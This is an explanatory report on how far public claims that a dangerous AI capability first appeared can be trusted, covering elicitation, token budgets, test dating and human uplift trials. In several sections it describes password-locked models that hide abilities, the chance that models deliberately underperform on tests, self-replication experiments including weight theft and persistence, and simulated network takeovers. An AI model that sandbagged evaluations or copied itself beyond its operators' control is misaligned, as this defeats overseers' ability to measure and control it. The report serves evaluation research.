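# How reliable are public claims that a dangerous AI capability has first appeared

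## What a claim of first appearance asserts

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, security firms, governments and academic researchers regularly announce that an AI system has done something dangerous for the first time. The system may have attacked a software flaw that nobody knew about, helped an untrained person with weapons-related biology, or run a cyberattack. A first-appearance claim is a public statement that an AI system has shown a given dangerous capability and that no AI system had shown it before.

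Officials use such claims in their planning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A first-appearance claim is often the evidence policymakers are waiting for, and its date affects how much time they think they have.

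### The five parts of a claim

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities in their glossary as the tasks that a person or system can perform and "how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions". The sentence "model M is the first to do X" leaves most of that out. A complete claim includes the task, the success rate, the conditions, the baseline and the date.

An invented case illustrates each part of such a claim. A developer, Aldermoor, trains a model called Larkspur from August 2025 to the end of January 2026. On 2 June 2026, Aldermoor announces that Larkspur is the first AI model to find and exploit a zero-day on its own. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is a working method of using a flaw to do something unauthorised. In the task behind the announcement, Larkspur was given the code of one mail-server program and had to find a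 flaw and write an exploit that lets an outsider read stored mail, which is narrower than "hacking" in general.

Larkspur succeeded in six of 20 attempts, a success rate of 30%. Whether that amounts to having the capability depends on the definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, offers a formal one, in which a model M has a capability if

average of m(M; q, p) over tasks q and prompts p ≥ τ

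where m is the score on one attempt and τ is a level that the average must clearly exceed, even when the wording of task and prompt changes a little. One lucky run does not meet this definition. It may still be dangerous, because an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked can try again. At 30% per attempt, and if the attempts are independent, five attempts give at least one success with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In laboratory biology feedback is slow and costly, so the rate per attempt counts for more.

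Evaluators often summarize success rates as a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, commonly 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. If a skilled researcher needs 40 hours for the mail-server task, that task is beyond Larkspur's 50% horizon, even though Larkspur sometimes completes it.

The test conditions include the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Larkspur's scaffold supplied a command line and a debugger. The model's token budget, the amount of text it could read and write in one attempt, was five million tokens (words or pieces of words). It received no human help and no hints about where the flaw lay. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that without such details, a capability claim "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". The model's name can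 also mislead. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, a single "model" may exist in many versions, with different tools, safety measures or fine-tuning (further training for some purpose). Aldermoor tested a version of Larkspur that does not refuse hacking requests. A reader who tries the public version will get a refusal and may wrongly conclude that the claim was false.

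The baseline is what the AI result is compared with, such as an earlier model, existing software, an expert, or a novice with only the internet. Aldermoor used its own previous model and a conventional program that feeds random input to software until something breaks, and neither produced an exploit. That supports the claim that the new model did better than those two baselines, but calling it the first AI model to produce an exploit would require a comparison with every rival, including unreleased ones. For claims about helping people, the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the baseline tools alone. Baselines are often vague. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, note that some developers describe a model as "above human average"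 without making clear how expert those humans were.

### Four dates and two delays

Aldermoor's announcement gave the public one date. The full history has four.

| Event | Date | Who knows at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur could do the task at a 30% success rate, with the best elicitation | 20 January 2026 | Nobody |
| Aldermoor first measured the ability | 15 March 2026 | Aldermoor |
| Aldermoor announced it | 2 June 2026 | Everyone |
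| Criminals first used Larkspur to break into a hospital's mail | 20 September 2026 | The criminals, and later perhaps the hospital |

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. No tester reaches the ideal of "the best elicitation". METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, set a more practical aim in its guidelines. The score should reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of elicitation, even if the tester has not done all of it.

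The capability date, 20 January, matters most for safety, and nobody observes it. It relates to the public date as follows:

announcement date = capability date + testing delay + disclosure delay

For Larkspur, the testing delay was 54 days and the disclosure delay was 79, so the public learned of the ability 133 days after it first existed. Testing delays happen because nobody has run the right test, because the testers gave the model too small a token budget, or because the technique that brings the ability out does not exist yet. These delays can continue after a model's release. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after developers released them.

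Disclosure delays have ordinary causes too. Aldermoor had to give the mail server's maintainers time to repair the flaw, and it wanted to publish the result in its system card, the report that accompanies a model and includes its safety tests. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In the same interview study, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, in which case the delay may never end. Selective disclosure means publishing some results and withholding or delaying others, so that the public record is misleading about which capabilities exist and how long they have existed.

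The formula does not include the date of first harm, which depends on who has access, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to release open-weight models (those that anyone can download), treats the lag between comparable releases, the time an attacker needs to find a substitute, and an actual attack as separate quantities. The paper puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models of similar performance, which gives a rough idea of how long criminals without access to Larkspur might wait for an equivalent. Harm can also come before the announcement, or before any developer has run a test. A confirmed attack in which the AI really did the work sets a latest possible date for the capability, because the AI must already have had it.

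### How tests bracket the true date

Aldermoor had tested Larkspur once before, on 1 October 2025, when it gave a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) the same task with the same scaffold and token budget. All 20 attempts failed. If the true success rate had been 30%, 20 failures in a row would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, so the October result is good evidence that Larkspur had not reached that rate under those settings. Together with the success on 15 March, it narrows the date to a 165-day window, but the two results do not show that the date was 20 January.

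Medical researchers face the same problem when they date HIV infections. *Antiretroviral Therapy to Prevent HIV Acquisition in Serodiscordant Couples* calls such a date "interval censored", meaning that it lies somewhere between the last negative test and the first positive one. A common shortcut is to assume the midpoint. *Towards Estimation of HIV-1 Date of Infection* compared midpoints with estimates from antibody levels in 350 Swedish patients and found that the true dates tended to be closer to the positive test. According to *HIV incidence declines in a rural South African population*, using midpoints can badly distort yearly infection rates when the gap between tests is a year or more. Larkspur's midpoint is 22 December, which is 29 days too early. AI developers tend to test around releases, or when they already suspect something, so there is little reason to expect the midpoint to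 be right.

More frequent checkpoints narrow the window. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked a simple ability, copying repeated random sequences, through the training of two public models from the Allen Institute for AI. In OLMo-1 the ability was below the study's threshold after 8 billion tokens of training text and above it by 12 billion. In OLMo-2 the corresponding points were 1 billion and 21 billion. The study also found that a small model from another family, Pythia, partly lost the underlying skill late in training, contrary to bracketing's assumption that an ability stays once it has arrived.

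It also assumes that the earlier test failed because the model lacked the capability. METR separates "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical concept, from "spurious" ones that a small fix would remove. Spurious failures include a bug cutting off the instructions, the model refusing on ethical grounds, and the model submitting its answer unchecked with most of its token budget unused. METR based these categories on experience and had not confirmed them by experiment. If a better scaffold would have let the October checkpoint succeed, the capability was already present by then, and the window in which it first appeared has no known beginning.

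The other end is firmer, though a success can also mislead, for example when the model has memorised the answer from its training data. The first recorded success may also not be the first. A rival of Aldermoor's may have matched Larkspur in February without announcing it. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write bug-finding programs, had to establish when information about known software flaws became public. Its audit treats the earliest documented event as proof that the information was public by that date, and leaves open whether an earlier source exists. Palaeontologists interpret the oldest known fossil of a species in the same way.

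### Eliciting an ability and creating one

If a model fails a test and then passes it after further training, the training may have created the ability or brought out one the model already had, in which case the capability dates from before the training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes these cases by the model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce under a finite budget. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours already in this set more frequent, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

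A higher score cannot settle which of the two has happened, and the mathematics shows why. In a common form of training, the model earns a reward R for good answers while a penalty of strength β holds it near its original behaviour. For two possible answers a and b, the best the training can achieve is

new odds of a against b = old odds × exp[(R(a) − R(b)) / β]

Suppose the original model writes one working exploit for every 1,000 failed ones, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the success rate from about 0.1% to about 96%. The ability looks new, but the original model already succeeded occasionally. Evaluators can test for this by checking whether the original model succeeds when given many more attempts. A new ability is more plausible when success requires a long chain of unlikely steps that the original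 model would not complete through ordinary repetition. Search, outside tools or new information can then help the model complete the chain.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often elicited the full ability without the password. This method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the hidden ability exceeds that of any human.

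Researchers draw the line between latent and absent abilities in different places. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts an ability as latent if prompting or steering brings it out, and as absent if it takes explicit training, whereas METR includes basic fine-tuning in elicitation. Li and Liu accept that there is no unique way to measure accessible support, and that what a model can reach depends on the budget. The date of first appearance therefore depends partly on the success rate in the claim. If the October checkpoint would have succeeded twice in 1,000 attempts, a test of 20 attempts would show no successes 96% of the time. The claim "Larkspur can do it at all" would then date from before October, while "Larkspur does it in 30% of attempts" would date from January.

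### Overstated claims, understated claims and "cannot rule out"

A claim is overstated if it is false, if it gives a date before the system had the ability, or if it credits the AI with work that someone or something else did. Aldermoor's claim would be overstated if an engineer had pointed Larkspur to the faulty file, or if the conventional bug-finder in its scaffold had located the flaw. A claim is understated if its date is too late or if it wrongly denies an ability. One announcement can do both, since Aldermoor might exaggerate how independently Larkspur worked and still date the ability 133 days too late.

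Denials get less scrutiny than announcements, and many rest on old or weak models. Gringras and Salahshoor screened 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. In the median paper, the models scored 10.45 points below the best public model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The gap was 3.52 points among papers that stated when they ran their tests. About half the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit shows how easily a wrong denial could arise, but it did not repeat any experiment with a stronger model, so it cannot establish how many denials are wrong.

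The statement "we cannot rule it out" is weaker than saying that a model has a capability or that it lacks one. It usually concerns a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by the developer, that calls for stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic was one of the developers that made such a statement that year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists similar warnings about chemical and cyber abilities and calls the science of evaluation "not fully mature". One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), distinguishes failing to rule out an ability from confirming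 it. If preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous ability, the developer runs deeper tests to find out whether the model has met the threshold.

The difference can be a matter of sample size. Suppose Aldermoor's threshold is a 10% success rate on the mail-server task. A model exactly at the threshold would fail all 20 attempts about 12% of the time, so after the October test, with no successes, Aldermoor could not rule out that Larkspur had reached it. Such a model would succeed six or more times in 20 only about 1% of the time, so in March Aldermoor could say that Larkspur was over the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. If Aldermoor had done so and published its October result, neither a headline that Larkspur "can hack mail servers" nor one that it "cannot" would have been supported.

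## Capability tests and how their settings move the date

Larkspur, the invented model, had five million tokens for each attempt at the mail-server task, but many real models can use far more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Irregular, a security firm, ran hacking tests with unusually large token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as too hard for any model, and would have dated the ability to a later model that could solve them with fewer tokens.

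### Token budgets

AISI and Irregular each gave a set of private hacking tasks to models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (a turn is roughly one action by the model and the response to it). A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI also supplied a compaction tool, which condenses earlier work so a long attempt still fits. Irregular did something similar.

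Earlier models had usually gained little from longer attempts, because they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from errors. In this study, all the models did better with a larger budget. The newer ones gained most, and benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow.

Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time AISI doubled the token budget. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase in tokens is 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If a developer had set its capability threshold at a 10% success rate, this model would fall short with 2 million tokens and pass with 4 million.

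A 50-million-token attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never as much as $60. An attacker can easily afford that, but evaluators pay it many times over because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each. Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this figure falls, then rises once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable guess at what an ordinary criminal would spend, but a state determined to get into one particular system may spend much more.

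AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that the results might not extend beyond hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar results appear in other fields. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks from those fields and compared scores at evaluators' usual compute budgets with scores at larger ones.

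| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
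| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on the software benchmarks had little room to improve because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely changed even with 600 times the tokens, so a small budget does not always hide an ability. But when McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed AISI's data on 71 short hacking exercises, they found that all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. Published scores on such exercises are therefore best read as minimums.

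The same paper finds that newer models solve tasks that older models could not, and succeed more reliably on tasks within their reach. Reductions in token use are less consistent. Many of the gains appear only at large budgets, so an evaluator who tests only with a small budget will underestimate progress between generations.

Feedback also affects scores. In half of the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer it submitted was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A hacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked, so a hacking test that allows only one submission, without feedback, is harder than the real task in that respect.

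### Two scores for one model

The scaffold can matter as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. It does not measure a dangerous ability, but the ARC Prize foundation, which runs it, publishes scores for the same model under two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

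OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, but only with the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026*. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had shown an even larger gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. The standard score fell to 38.6% when the testers requested medium reasoning effort, while the adapted score stayed above 98% at medium effort and higher. The adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000, because the model did not have to redo its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% in its opening summary.

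Suppose forecasters had agreed beforehand to count a score of 90% as mastery of the games. AI reached that level by 3 September 2026 with the adapted setup, but even GPT-6.2 Astra had not reached it in November with the standard setup. The standard setup is better for comparing developers because everyone gets the same software. The better-performing setup is the relevant one for dating when a dangerous ability first appeared, because attackers choose their own setup.

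### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, with its own reports of what the model could do to real software. AISI, an outside tester, ran the model on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

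AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. It published the results for the first in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the results for the later one in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Range | First checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Not solved | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |

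The earlier checkpoint was the first model to complete The Last Ones in AISI's tests, and the later one was the first to complete Cooling Tower. Both claims accurately describe the test results, but it is harder to tell from them when the abilities arose.

Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model on The Last Ones, also had ten attempts and completed none. A model with a true success rate of p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 26%, so ten failures don't rule out a true rate of roughly that size. If Opus 4.6 could complete the attack one time in five, it had about a one-in-nine chance of failing all ten attempts. The ability would then be at least two months older than the record suggests, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February.

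Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if two models are equally good. With ten attempts per model, that probability is 21% for zero successes against three, and 37% for three against six. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant only if the probability is below 5%, and both figures are well above that. The 21% figure also applies to Cooling Tower if the earlier checkpoint had ten attempts there, but AISI does not give that number. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

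The average number of steps completed makes it more likely that Mythos Preview really was better than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, and this measure contains more information than a count of complete successes. The comparison between the two checkpoints is less certain, because chance alone could have produced the difference in completed attacks. AISI concludes from this comparison that later versions of one model can change estimates of what AI can do, which is still plausible.

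The first checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower also revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections of the range.

These tests can also date an ability too early. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. The results show when a model could take over a small, poorly defended network. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

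### From a low score to a late date

When an ability is growing steadily, a test that understates it also dates it late, and the size of the delay is easy to calculate. Suppose that time horizons double every D months and that a test understates the true horizon by a factor of k. When the true horizon reaches some threshold, the measured horizon is only 1/k of the way there. It needs log₂(k) more doublings, and each takes D months:

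delay in months = D × log₂(k)

With D = 4.7 and k = 4, the test dates the crossing 9.4 months late.

The factor k can be large. METR's original method, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out in full, assumes that a model's log odds of success fall in a straight line each time the task length doubles:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the success rate, t is the time a human needs, α reflects the model's ability and β is the steepness of the decline. In AISI's hypothetical example, a larger token budget raises the success rate from 5% to 30%, which adds 2.1 to the log odds. If β is 0.6, a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the larger budget lengthens the horizon by 3.5 doublings, or a k of about 11. At 4.7 months per doubling, an evaluator with the small budget would report the crossing more than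 16 months late.

The doubling time is also uncertain. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. The revision cuts the projected time for a tenfold increase from 27 months to 16. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it does not depend on one result. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trend lines, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or an isolated jump.

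AISI deliberately used a low cap of 2.5 million tokens per task for these estimates. Keeping the cap constant makes old and new models comparable, but AISI says it understates what the newest models can do. Under the cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. At 4.7 months per doubling, a rough projection from that one model reaches eight hours in about August 2027. But in the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

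Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so k is probably growing, which would make the measured doubling time too long. If the cap held back every model equally, it would delay the dates without affecting the doubling time. If k doubled every 12 months, a true doubling time of 3.4 months would look like 4.7. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or deliberately underperform, and either would add to the delay.

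The delay formula assumes that every doubling of the time horizon is equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks and found that tasks taking people about 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than those taking about 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, a slightly better scaffold can lengthen the horizon a great deal, and the formula will then exaggerate the delay.

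Measurements of how long tasks take people add another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for differences between the people METR timed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that would move the date by almost five months either way. The pace of progress is therefore better established than the date on which any model crossed a particular threshold.

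### Tests that are too easy

A test cannot date an ability beyond its hardest task. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on those six. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the token cap. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. It could conclude that the models had passed the top of the scale, but it could not tell by how much or date anything harder.

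METR ran into the same difficulty with software. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the enlarged set was nearly too easy by early March. She gave Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which amounts to over 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The result therefore could not place Opus 4.6 on the trend to within a year.

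METR responded with longer tasks. Its report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are part of the reason, because establishing how long each one takes means paying skilled people to work on it for days.

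Many important tasks also have no answer that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of METR's tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. A claim that AI can do such work for the first time depends on who grades the work and how strictly, so its date is harder to defend than the date of a working exploit.

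AI systems may also do better on tidy, checkable tasks than in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons also doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would mean that the ability to do real work arrives about 20 months after the benchmark date. Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing more slowly than that. The ratios are rough because they compare extrapolations with company data gathered in a different way. Still, they suggest that unrealistically clean tasks can make an ability appear too early, the opposite of the error caused by a small token budget.

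### Abilities that turn up after release

Some abilities appear only when someone finds the right prompt. Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" at the start of an OpenAI model's answer. Without further training, the model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. The phrase also helped the largest version of the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020, so standard tests had underrated that model's abilities for about two years.

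Researchers also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests of current models give little warning of what larger ones will be able to do.

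Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent jumps in AI capability come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰. As p rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, that chance rises from 11% to 35% to 60%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls gradually from 2 to 1 to 0.5. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Larger test samples also showed that small models that had appeared to score zero sometimes succeeded.

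The same arithmetic applies to The Last Ones. If its 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed each step 90% of the time would complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 96.3% per step it would complete 30%, and at 98.4% it would complete 60%. The real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a modest improvement per step can produce a headline about the first complete takeover. The average number of steps completed gave an earlier signal, since Opus 4.6 was halfway through the attack before any model had finished it.

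Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergence, replied to Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring is often right, because a sum that is nearly correct is still wrong. This matters for safety because an attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps may gain nothing of value. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some abilities stay at the level of guessing until a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain value, even with smooth scoring, so the choice of metric cannot fully explain those jumps. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, showed that training smaller models on a task makes the jump appear at a lower level of general ability. In some cases, they used this to predict correctly whether models trained with up to four times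 as much computation would have the ability.

The dispute is partly about which event to count as a capability's first appearance. The first complete success matters most to a potential victim. Evaluators who want warning of it should also track partial progress, and should try fine-tuning weaker models before concluding that those models lack the ability.

### The self-replication "red line"

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI could replicate itself, which many safety researchers regard as a critical threshold. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, gave two openly available models a software scaffold that let them run commands on a computer, and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate, running copy in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so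 in 90%. Both were weaker than the leading closed models of the time, whose developers had rated their self-replication risk at the lowest level.

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks were different. The Fudan models had to find their own files on a machine they already controlled, copy them and start a second instance. That takes some planning, but a competent system administrator could do it with a few commands. People worry about self-replication because an AI system might spread to computers its operators do not control and keep running there. To do that, it would have to get past security, obtain money or computing power, and avoid removal.

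AISI's researchers tested these harder parts separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides the ability into obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights (the files that contain it), installing a copy on new computers, and staying there for long periods. The researchers built 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five leading models on them. The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and steal weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass service providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

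The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. It met that standard on nine groups when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The standard is lenient, since a success rate of about 7% per attempt is enough to meet it. The full ability would also require success at every stage. For example, a model that succeeded at each of the four stages 60% of the time would complete the whole sequence in about 13% of attempts.

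In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but it still thought the models unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. Those figures predate Mythos Preview, whose takeovers of simulated networks bear on one of the missing parts, gaining control of other people's computers. AI could copy itself on a machine it already controlled by December 2024 at the latest, and earlier models may well have managed it too. The Fudan experiment did not test whether AI could escape onto other people's computers, so it cannot be used to date that ability.

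## Trials that compare people with and without AI

An AI agent that takes over a computer network does the work itself, but a person must still plan a biological weapon, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. AI adds to the danger only if it helps that person do some of this better than they could without it. A chatbot's accurate answer about a virus changes little, however alarming it looks, if the person could have found the same answer with a search engine in ten minutes.

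Researchers therefore measure uplift by comparing people who have AI with a control group who have only the internet. They often state it as a ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 3 means that it tripled the success rate.

### From demonstrations to control groups

In 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which people without scientific training questioned chatbots about dangerous biology. The chatbots supplied dual-use information, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. But Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the exercise had no control group. The exercise showed that chatbots would give such information to beginners, but beginners with a search engine might have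 found just as much.

Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, a US research institute, published a study with a control group in January 2024. Fifteen teams played attackers planning a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. Experts judged how viable the plans were, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if AI had no effect, as 0.64. With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been statistically significant.

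The same month, Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The trial therefore had a control group, although Gupta and colleagues list it among studies without one. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' scores by 0.25 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant. Comparing 25 people with 25 others reliably detects only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations (the typical spread of scores) or more, so smaller gains, including ones that might matter, would usually go unnoticed.

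Neither study found that AI was dangerous, and neither was large enough to show that it was safe.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, compares AI models with expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. The model outscored 94% of them.

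All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for many apparent jumps in ability, also makes this gap look larger than it is. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer has to include every true statement and no false one. If the judgements are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time gets 24% of five-statement questions right, while someone with 85% accuracy gets 44%.

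The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and could use any resource except AI or colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). They would probably have scored higher with a day to investigate.

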